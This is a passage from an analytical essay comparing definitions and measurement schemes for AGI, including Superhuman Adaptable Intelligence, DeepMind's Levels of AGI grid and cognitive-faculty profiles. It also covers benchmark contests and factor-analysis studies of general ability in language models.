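The scopes don't form a single scale from wide to narrow, because "anything important" and "anything humans can do" overlap without either containing the other. Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence is important, but people can't do it well unaided. People can balance a spoon on their nose, though doing so is hardly important.

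OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns performing tasks rather than learning them, and its scope is close to the important things humans do. Demis Hassabis's definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can, also concerns performing tasks but has a wider scope. Chollet's formula concerns learning.

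Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has the widest scope, and Goldfeder and colleagues read it as emphasizing ability over adaptability. That reading is debatable, because an agent can't earn much reward in an unfamiliar environment without learning how it works.

Goldfeder and colleagues then reject the existing definitions. They think a good definition must be feasible, self-consistent and assessable. They argue that a system that can do literally anything is impossible, and that a definition limited to human tasks contradicts itself by using the word "general". Their list of faulty definitions includes OpenAI's twice, once misattributed to a Google DeepMind paper. They fault it in one entry for inconsistency and in the other because a test of performance would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

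They believe that definitions based on learning avoid this last problem, since testers can measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The advantage is smaller than they suggest. A test of learning also needs a set of tasks, and if testers can estimate learning speed from a sample of tasks, they can estimate performance from a sample too. The tasks in a learning test also have to be new, because practice on them beforehand spoils the test. ARC-AGI has gone through three versions since 2019, and a fourth is on the way.

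A learning test can also be too specialized. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, warns that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Performance definitions may instead be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. The paper, from June 2026, treats the low ARC-AGI-2 scores of 2025 as a sign of how far machines were from human learning. By December the best score was above 90 percent, which would have counted as general intelligence under any definition that equated it with solving these puzzles.

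### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). (Ban used the same abbreviation for super AI.) A system with SAI could learn to outperform humans at human tasks and also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It would not need all these skills at once.

The paper's abstract says the system can learn to exceed humans at anything *important* that they can do, while the formal definition says it can adapt to exceed them at *any* task they can do. A system that could never learn some unimportant task that humans can do might meet the first version but would fail the second. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* quotes the abstract's version, which also agrees better with the paper's conclusion.

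SAI is measured by how fast a system acquires new skills, so the result depends on the unit of speed. AlphaZero learned chess in very little time but needed a very large number of practice games. The paper's conclusion mentions speed and efficiency "under realistic resource constraints" but does not specify how to trade time against data, computing or money. It also does not specify how good a system must become before a skill counts as acquired. Beating the best person would be the natural threshold, given the goal of exceeding humans, but it would give no score to a system that learned a thousand jobs to an ordinary professional standard in an afternoon.

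The larger gap is that utility is left undefined. SAI includes tasks outside the human domain only if they are useful, because otherwise it would have to cover infinitely many pointless ones. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions, but leave the choice to others because they think it hardly affects their argument.

The definition of utility does affect the measurement. By market value, changing a baby's diaper is worth something at a daycare center and nothing at home. Suppose one system learns a typical office job in a day and a typical caring job in 100 days, while another takes 20 days for either. If the definition gives office work 90 percent of the weight, the first system averages about 11 days per job and learns faster than the second. If the two kinds of work count equally, the first averages about 50 days and is much slower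 than the second. Without a definition of utility, people could not agree on which system was closer to SAI, and the proposal would fail its own requirement that a goal be assessable.

### Specialists and general learners

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best systems to be specialists. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They point to AlphaFold's success and to negative transfer, which occurs when tasks compete for capacity in one network and performance on them gets worse.

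AlphaZero is perhaps the best small-scale example of what they want, since one learning procedure produced a separate expert for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls it the first program to show that a system could be both general and strong. DeepMind's paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second. Stockfish, a leading program built specifically for chess, examined 70 million and lost their match. The trained chess network could play only chess, but the method that produced it was more general than the one behind Stockfish.

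This brings SAI closer to general intelligence than its name suggests. In his reply to LeCun, reported by The Decoder, Hassabis also defined generality by what a system can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" for human learning and care much more about how fast a system learns, but they too want a learner that can take on a very wide range of tasks.

Language models are harder to classify as specialized. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude, which also writes software and analyzes company accounts. LeCun remained skeptical about general intelligence, according to the French podcast Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, and pointed out that current systems still can't do some physical and practical tasks that a child learns naturally. That is a fair point about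 breadth, but the proof shows that a model can reach the top of a specialized field without being built only for that field.

Goldfeder and colleagues respond to such cases by saying that some broad models are specialized internally. These models send each query through only some of their parameters, and different parts handle different kinds of input. If this counts as specialization, the claim that specialists win becomes very hard to refute, because almost any successful general model could turn out to be a collection of specialists.

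The paper also argues against relying on language models of the usual kind, which generate text one piece at a time. It cites LeCun's argument that their errors accumulate. If the chance of a mistake at each step is e, the chance of getting through n steps without one is:

P = (1 − e)^n

With a 1 percent chance of error per step, a model has about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps correctly and about a 0.004 percent chance of completing 1,000. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them. Claude Fable 5.2's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had far more than 1,000 steps. A proof checker can reject a faulty step, and the model can then try another.

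Goldfeder and colleagues prefer self-supervised learning and world models, which let a system predict the results of an action before taking it. LeCun is working on this approach himself, and contributed to a robot world model by Ying Wang and colleagues that NYU CDS, New York University's data science center, reported on in November 2026. But unlike Ban in 2017, Goldfeder and colleagues don't make a technique part of the definition, so a language model that learned fast enough would qualify as SAI.

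### Placing the test systems

Placement on both grids depends on whether training by the developer counts as learning, so the table gives two placements on Ban's 2017 grid. The learn-or-do map was designed for definitions, and none of these systems fully covers any of its four scopes, so the last column shows only the kind of task each system handles.

| System | Ban's grid, if training counts | Ban's grid, if only learning in use counts | Do or learn, as released | Kind of task |
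|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Weak narrow | Weak narrow | Do | Human, important |
| Deep Blue | Weak narrow | Weak narrow | Do | Human, importance doubtful |
| AlphaZero | Strong narrow | Weak narrow | Do | Human, importance doubtful |
| MuZero | Strong narrow | Weak narrow | Do | Human, importance doubtful |
| AlphaFold 2 | Strong narrow | Weak narrow | Do | Important, largely beyond unaided humans |
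| Gato | Weak general | No cell fits | Do | Human, mixed importance |
| GPT-2 | Between strong narrow and weak general | Between weak narrow and weak general | Do, with slight learning | Human, mostly important |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Between weak and strong general | Between weak and strong general | Both | Human and important, with some tasks beyond what people had managed |

AlphaZero and MuZero move down the grid if training doesn't count as learning, although the programs are unchanged. Their training procedures would go on the learning side, because those procedures can produce a player for a new game.

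AlphaFold 2's scope depends on whether its task is described as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence alone or as finding out the protein's shape. People largely cannot do the first, but they could do the second long before AlphaFold, through slow and expensive experiments. The program did much the same job for biologists under either description.

Gato does not fit any cell in the stricter version of Ban's grid, because it has hundreds of skills but learns almost nothing once released. Calling it weak narrow AI would group it with the calculator, but weak general AI implies an ability to learn that it mostly lacks. Ban's later terms describe it better, as general in capability and narrow in function.

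Fable 5.2 is much too capable for the cell that Ban illustrated with a worm and a mouse. But strong general AI must be able to learn anything and match a healthy person at any intellectual feat, and Ban thought it would need to experience the world through a body. Fable doesn't meet the learning requirement, because it keeps nothing in its weights after a conversation.

The model could also write and train a specialist program for a task that it does badly itself. If that program beat every human at the task, Fable's own network would have learned nothing, but its owner could use the new skill. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure how quickly an agent acquires skills, so they would have to decide whether to count the programs an agent builds as part of the agent.

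## The grid that crosses breadth with performance: Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grid, usually called Levels of AGI, with performance down the side and breadth across the top. Ban's 2017 grid and the learn-or-do map have no separate axis for performance. One of the eight, Shane Legg, had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel two decades earlier. The researchers presented the grid at a machine learning conference in summer 2024 (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024, *Position*) and revised the paper in September 2025.

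### Six principles

Morris and colleagues began by examining the strengths and faults of nine existing ideas about AGI. One came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million over several months. The researchers liked that the test was a complex, real-world task, but they thought it too narrow and worried about the risks of an AI that pursued only profit.

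From this review they drew six principles for a definition of AGI:

- *Capabilities, not processes.* What matters is what a system can do. It need not think as people do or be conscious.
- *Generality and performance.* A definition needs both. Two other researchers had argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could do so many things. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics but is often wrong does not yet perform well enough.
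- *Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones.* A robot body makes a system more general, but AGI does not require one. It does require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help.
- *Potential, not deployment.* A system that could do a job counts, even if the law or its owner's caution keeps it from doing so.
- *Ecological validity.* Tests should resemble real tasks that people value, including for social or artistic reasons, even if such tasks are hard to score.
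- *The path, not a single endpoint.* A series of levels is more useful than one finishing line. The model here was the set of levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

### The cells

The grid has six levels and two columns. The examples are those of Morris and colleagues, who call the placements approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
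|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None stated | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson, detectors of abusive comments | None yet |
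| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | None yet |

SHRDLU, from around 1970, moved blocks in a simulated world in response to typed English. Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small online jobs for pay, so it can handle almost any task, but the workers supply the intelligence. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". The levels in the general column have their own names, from "Emerging AGI" at Level 1 to artificial superintelligence at Level 5.

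The ratings in the general column date from late 2023. Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots of that September were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. The mathematics rating is now badly out of date, since Claude Fable 5.2 has produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

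Two placements are odd. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, so its performance would put it at Level 5. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they don't regard it as AI. That judgment is about how it works, so it fits poorly with their first principle. Deep Blue is a level below AlphaZero, although it beat the world chess champion. Morris and colleagues don't explain why, but Deep Blue won narrowly and lost one of the six games, so it arguably did not outperform every person.

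There is also no level for an AI that does worse than an unskilled person. GPT-2, for example, answered questions about a passage less reliably than an ordinary reader. This puts it below Level 1 on that task, but Level 0 is only for things that aren't AI.

### Percentiles of which people?

From Level 2 up, testers compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. To judge whether a program writes English competently, for example, they would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

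The choice of comparison group makes a large difference for rare skills. Suppose 20 of 100 adults can read sheet music, and a program reads it better than 10 of them. Compared with those 20, the program is at the 50th percentile, which makes it Competent. It also beats the 80 who can't read music, so among all 100 adults it would be at the 90th percentile and rated Expert.

Comparing a system with skilled people seems right for most purposes. A hospital that wants help reading X-rays needs to know how a program compares with people trained to read them, not with the general public. But the result depends on who counts as skilled. A chess program could be at the 99th percentile of people who know the rules and near the bottom among professionals. For many tasks, such as comforting a friend, there is no obvious line between the skilled and the unskilled.

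Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the people an AI system is compared with should have software to help them. They lean toward making the comparison realistic, and give the example of a self-driving car. If the alternative to the car is a driver with automatic braking and lane warnings, comparing it with a driver who has neither does little to show whether it is safe enough.

### What "most tasks" means

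A general system performs at different levels on different tasks, and the grid gives it a single rating, which is the minimum level it reaches on *most* tasks. A Competent general system must perform at or above the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and it may be Expert or even Superhuman on a few.

A system might score at the 99th, 97th, 95th, 93rd, 92nd, 91st, 70th, 60th, 55th and 20th percentiles of skilled adults on tests of ten tasks. To rate it, a tester decides how many of the ten tasks must reach a level, then takes the lowest score among that many of its best results. If six tasks must reach the level, the rating is based on the sixth-highest score, the 91st percentile.

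| Meaning of "most" | Tasks that must reach the level | Weakest score that counts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 6 | 91 | Expert |
| 80 percent | 8 | 60 | Competent |
| 90 percent | 9 | 55 | Competent |
| Every task | 10 | 20 | Emerging |

The same test results support three ratings. If a government prepared for large job losses when a system was rated "Expert" but did nothing when it was rated "Emerging", its policy would depend on a percentage that nobody has set.

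The paper's wording supports three different ratings for the example system. Morris and colleagues write that a system which passes "the majority" of a future benchmark at some level can be assumed to have that level of generality, which would make the example system Expert. A few sentences later they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, which would make it Competent. They also write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, a tester need only identify tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Read strictly, that would keep the system at Emerging because of a single bad score, such as the 20.

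The rating also depends on how the testers divide the work, even if the system stays the same. Suppose they split the example system's worst task into four smaller ones, and the system scores at the 20th percentile on each. The list now has 13 tasks, and the six Expert scores are no longer a majority, so the rating under the loosest rule falls from Expert to Competent. Under the 80 percent rule, 11 tasks have to reach the level, and the rating falls from Competent to Emerging.

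One advantage of a minimum over an average is that a system can't make up for weak tasks by getting even better at strong ones. Under the 80 percent rule, the example system stays Competent however much it improves on its best six tasks. To become Expert, it would have to bring two of the others up to the 90th percentile.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a single rating hides differences in performance across tasks, so they recommend that developers document each model's mix of levels, partly for safety. A model that became very good at chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous, and its overall level wouldn't reveal this. For the example system, the documentation could list all ten tasks at Emerging or above, nine at Competent or above, six at Expert or above and one at Exceptional. This is only slightly longer than the single rating and doesn't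 require a definition of "most".

### Where learning went

The grid includes learning in the heading of its general column, which requires a wide range of tasks "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", but doesn't give it a separate axis. Morris and colleagues consider learning essential because developers can't prepare a system in advance for every use. They also suggest that a system that gains the ability to learn may reach the next level sooner.

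"Levels of AGI" doesn't specify whether a system must pass tests of learning or whether learning is one task among many. If a benchmark had 100 tasks and a pass mark of 90, a system could fail every test of learning and still qualify as general. If learning were compulsory, the same system would not count as general. It wouldn't fit the narrow category either, because its many unrelated skills aren't a clearly scoped set.

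Gato does hundreds of tasks but learns almost nothing new from a prompt. Eric Drexler imagined a more extreme case, a machine that outdoes every expert but can't learn. It would be at or near the top of the grid's general column if learning is optional, and in no cell if learning is required.

The grid also doesn't specify what kind of learning counts. Morris and colleagues put chatbots in the general column in 2023, though the chatbots' weights did not change after release. This placement implies either that learning within a conversation is enough or that a general system doesn't need to learn.

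| System | Place in the grid | Source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Level 0, narrow | Superhuman at arithmetic |
| Deep Blue | Level 4, narrow | Beat the world champion |
| AlphaZero | Level 5, narrow | None, if each network counts as a system |
| MuZero | Level 5, narrow, for board games | Lower on some Atari games |
| AlphaFold 2 | Level 5, narrow | None |
| Gato | No clear cell | Broad, but hardly learns |
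| GPT-2 | Level 1 at best, column unclear | Some tasks below an unskilled person |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General, level unsettled | Pass mark, and no percentiles for people |

Morris and colleagues placed the calculator, Deep Blue, AlphaZero and AlphaFold on the grid. The other placements follow from their definitions, as far as those definitions allow. Fable 5.2 would very likely count as Competent or better if reaching that level on a bare majority of office tasks were enough. A firmer rating would require its percentile among skilled adults on an agreed list of tasks, and Anthropic's published benchmark scores don't measure this.

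### Two columns and an unwritten test

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general. AlphaFold, which does one thing, counts as narrow, and so does a voice assistant that sets alarms, plays music, reads out the weather and answers simple questions. A developer could add skills to a narrow system for years before it counted as general, and the grid doesn't specify where that change happens. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels for AI agents were meant to fill the gap between narrow and general.

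Morris and colleagues list language models in both columns, as Emerging in the general one and as Competent in the narrow one for the subset of tasks they do well. This is a reasonable description, but it means that a system's column depends partly on which of its tasks the tester has in mind.

A finer scale of breadth would need a list of tasks, which the paper deliberately doesn't supply. Morris and colleagues give three reasons. Writing a benchmark for AGI is very complex and should involve many organizations and academic fields. Nobody could list everything a sufficiently general system can do, so the benchmark would have to be "living", with an agreed procedure for adding tasks. Finally, they hesitate to set a pass mark because individual people are generally intelligent even though they do badly at some tasks. The right mark is therefore probably below 100 percent, and research would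 have to determine how far below.

These are good reasons not to draw up a list hastily, especially since the paper comes from Google DeepMind, whose products the list would rate. A living benchmark also has the advantage that developers can't train a system on tasks that testers haven't written yet. But its ratings would not be stable. A system could lose its level because testers added ten tasks that it did badly on, and a rating from 2026 might mean something different from the same rating in 2028.

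Two of the principles are also in some tension. Under the principle of potential, a system deserves credit for the best it can do, while ecological validity means that tests should reflect what people actually get from it. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, though it often gave hands the wrong number of fingers. They add that it may have been only Competent for most users, because getting a good picture took enough skill that people bought and sold well-written prompts. The grid doesn't specify which of the two levels counts as the rating.

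### Ten faculties in place of a list of tasks

Two and a half years after the grid, a Google DeepMind team that again included Morris and Legg tried to make it measurable. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists mental abilities instead of tasks. It draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to identify ten "faculties", the last two of which combine several of the others.

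| Faculty | What it covers | One of its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from the senses or from text | Counting the objects in a picture |
| Generation | Producing speech, text, movements or computer commands | Using tools |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Gaining new knowledge and skills | Learning by watching others |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remembering to buy milk once at the store |
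| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation |
| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely one's answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Directing behavior toward a goal | Suppressing a habit that no longer fits |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular domain | Predicting how objects will fall |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding suitably | Working out what someone else believes |

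With this list, evaluators may not need to test a system on every task. If all mental work draws on some combination of these ten faculties, testing them should predict how a system does on untested tasks. Burnell and colleagues call this a hypothesis. They expect a system that can't plan, for example, to struggle with long jobs with many steps, but they add that the link between each faculty and real work still needs evidence.

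The hypothesis is riskier for machines than for people. Psychologists have spent decades comparing people's test results with how they do at school and at work. A test that predicts whether a person will be a good accountant might not predict how well a language model does accounting, because the model may pass the test in a different way. François Chollet's warning against inferring general ability from skill at chess also applies.

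#### The test protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system in three stages. In the first, testers give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible, so that testers can trace a failure to its cause. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and they should stay private so that no developer can train on them. An independent organization should check the tasks and the results.

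In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least a high-school education or its equivalent.

Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a representative sample of people, while the grid compares it with skilled adults, so the 50th percentile in their scheme does not correspond to Level 2 in the grid. A model that knows as much law as the median lawyer is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, but it would know more law than nearly everyone in a representative sample. Burnell and colleagues also count legal and medical knowledge as part of memory, so a model trained on textbooks could get a very high memory percentile without matching a specialist in anything.

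The third stage combines the results into a *cognitive profile*, which gives the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe three examples. A system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten faculties will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

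All three examples depend on the weakest faculty, which nearly answers the question that the phrase "most tasks" left open. If the ten percentiles in the earlier example were scores on the ten faculties, the score of 20 alone would put the system in the weakest group, however high the others were. Burnell and colleagues state that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence.

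Most people would not meet that standard, which requires scoring above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would meet it (1 in 2^10). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is higher, but it must be well below half. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above every median matches the abilities of at least half the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but the system may not match half the people on all ten at once, because someone who does worse than the system at reasoning may do better at social cognition.

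Their claim about the 99th percentile is better supported. At most 1 percent of people can beat such a system on any given faculty, so at most 10 percent can beat it on at least one of the ten. The other 90 percent or more do no better than the system on any of them.

#### What the profile leaves to judgment

Somebody still has to choose the tasks within each faculty and decide how to combine the results. The taxonomy lists six kinds of learning, from forming concepts to picking up languages. Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on five of them and at the 5th on learning by watching. A simple average gives 80, which suggests a good learner. Burnell and colleagues call averaging the simplest approach and suggest that a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker might do better. With either method, a faculty's score can hide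 a serious weakness, much as a single level does.

The profile covers learning better than the grid did because it scores learning separately, so a broad system that learns poorly will have a visible gap. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or within a prompt, and they hold that a robust system should also retain what it learns. They count failing to take something in as a failure of learning and losing it later as a failure of memory. A model that masters a game during a conversation but forgets it by the next day would therefore do well on learning and badly on memory, though testers would have to wait until the next day to detect the memory failure.

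They recommend testing the whole product, including its instructions, its tools and any other models it calls. They argue that companies often don't disclose how these parts fit together, and that a buyer learns little about the product from testing the model alone. They accept the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the effect can be.

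Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a test of how much history it remembers will instead measure how well it searches. Giving the human participants the same internet access makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Burnell and colleagues leave this problem to be resolved for each test.

### Results since March 2026

The paper's profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a measured profile of a real system since. The main obstacle was a shortage of tests. Burnell and colleagues found good benchmarks for some areas, including problem solving and perception, but large gaps in others. Many of the existing benchmarks are also public, so the answers may be in models' training data.

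Google tried to fill the gaps with a contest on Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to one entrant in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the premise was that general benchmarks don't separate recall from reasoning, so a model that seems to solve a new problem may be matching it to something in its training data.

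Entrants had a month. A winner of the executive functions prize describes the work in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. The author first considered metacognition and wanted to avoid asking a model how confident it was, since the number it gives may be unrelated to what it does. A bet reveals more about the model's confidence. If a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $4 and declining to answer costs nothing, a player who wants to maximize expected winnings should answer only when more than 80 percent sure. By varying the stakes, a tester can infer the confidence behind the model's choices.

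The winning entry, Turn Bench, applies the same idea to planning. In one set of games, the player either gathers resources by hand each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them. The goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days building a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It described this as a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

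In another set, which resembles a simplified Pokémon battle, the player has to discover which creature beats which. The model Qwen3-30B found a good match on its third turn but kept rechecking the bad ones for about ten more turns. By the time it settled on a plan, the rules had reversed, and it didn't explore again.

Both were small models even in the spring of 2026, so their failures are poor evidence about frontier models in December. Turn Bench also differs greatly from the protocol that Burnell and colleagues had in mind. Its human baseline was only five people, who all found the battle games trivial, so it can show that a failing model is worse than those five but can't place the model at a percentile of the adult population. The author also doubts that scores on such games carry over to practical work.

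Burnell and Kelly had promised results for June 1. The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also reports that readers of the forum Hacker News complained that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. In any case, someone would still have to keep the winning entries' questions private, have them checked and run them on a large sample of people.

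In November, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test with a different aim. Its 544 prompts measure how reliable models are (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The questions are elementary, such as counting blocks or reading a sign. They come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on 92.4 percent.

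Requiring a model to be right every time lowers its score quickly. A model that answers 98 percent of single questions correctly will get all four questions in a family right only about 92 percent of the time, if its errors are independent. The Levels of AGI grid doesn't specify whether a percentile describes a system's typical attempt or its worst one. If a model answers the same question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, its level could depend on which attempt counts.

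## Whether two axes are enough: uneven abilities and missing dimensions

A single performance level describes a general system well only if its abilities rise roughly together. For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether people's abilities do, and researchers have recently applied the same statistical methods to language models.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that one underlying variable, general intelligence, or *g*, explains the pattern.

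To measure how strong the pattern is, researchers often look for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If K tests all correlate with each other equally, at r, its share of the differences is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

With ten unrelated tests (r = 0), the share is 10 percent. It rises to 55 percent if r is 0.5 and to 100 percent if the tests rank everyone identically.

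Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that *g*, the general factor, usually explains 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's test results. Values of *g* from test batteries that different psychologists built independently correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts performance at school and at work. Still, a single number leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

Researchers dispute why test scores correlate. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that every test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the tests draw on some of the same ones. A single score summarizes a person's results equally well under either explanation.

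### The general factor in language models

Studies of language models treat the models as test takers and AI benchmarks as the tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early ones. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three separate factors among 29 models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac later found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. According to Krakauer, they thought it reflected accumulated knowledge more than intelligence.

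Newer studies mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one dominant factor across 156 models and concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard snapshot from July 6, 2026.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
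| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor, 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor, 79% |

The samples are smaller than they look. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five of the main ones. Zhu's 96 entries include some models several times, at different settings for reasoning length. The number of factors also depends on the statistical rule used. Zhu cites a study that found eight factors among 60 models.

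Some of the correlation arises because newer models tend to be better at everything, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu made a similar correction but measured the general factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, which fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. So a strong general factor remains among models of the same age.

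Krakauer argues that this factor has weakened as developers have started to specialize. Its share was 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among those released in the next six months. But each figure comes from seven models, and no second factor passed his significance test in any period.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor. Seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a sign of hidden trade-offs, such as between knowledge and coding, but the subtraction itself produces most of the effect. His general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on others, and with five benchmarks the typical correlation has to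 be about −1/4. When he removed only the time trend, all ten correlations were positive, meaning that models that were good for their age on one benchmark tended to be good on the others too.

A single number still leaves out some of the differences between systems' abilities. Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or jobs with many steps. Zhu predicted the scores on each of these four from the other eleven benchmarks, using either the general factor alone or several factors. Using several factors was slightly more accurate, reducing the squared error across the four by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The methods that predicted best did better with several factors on both these four benchmarks and the other eight, but methods built from decision trees did better on the four with the general factor alone.

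### Ranking models is different from comparing them with people

These studies support ranking language models by a single score, but they compare models only with each other, so they don't support rating a model at a single human level.

Suppose three models are at the 90th, 94th and 98th percentiles of people in mathematics, and at the 10th, 14th and 18th in interpreting pictures. The two abilities correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet every model is far better than most people at mathematics and far worse at interpreting pictures. This gap doesn't show up in the statistics because researchers first rescale each benchmark so that the average model scores zero.

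The strength of the general factor also depends on the choice of benchmarks and systems. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis, because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 to at most 66. All the systems are language models. AlphaFold 2 and Deep Blue could not take any of these tests, and a calculator would get a perfect score in arithmetic and zero on everything else. Including more such systems would weaken the general factor.

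### Ten domains

Comparing AI with people requires a human standard for each ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets one by defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from decades of factor analyses of human test scores. The list has ten broad domains, each worth 10 points.

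| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, as we would expect from a general factor. But its profile is very uneven, which many researchers call "jagged". It gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, such as remembering the plot of a film that a user described last weekend.

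The true profile is probably more uneven than these scores, because the score in each domain is capped at 10. A model that can pass a calculus exam and one that can prove new theorems would both get full marks in mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the project's website. Neither is current, so the totals are poor evidence about the models of December 2026.

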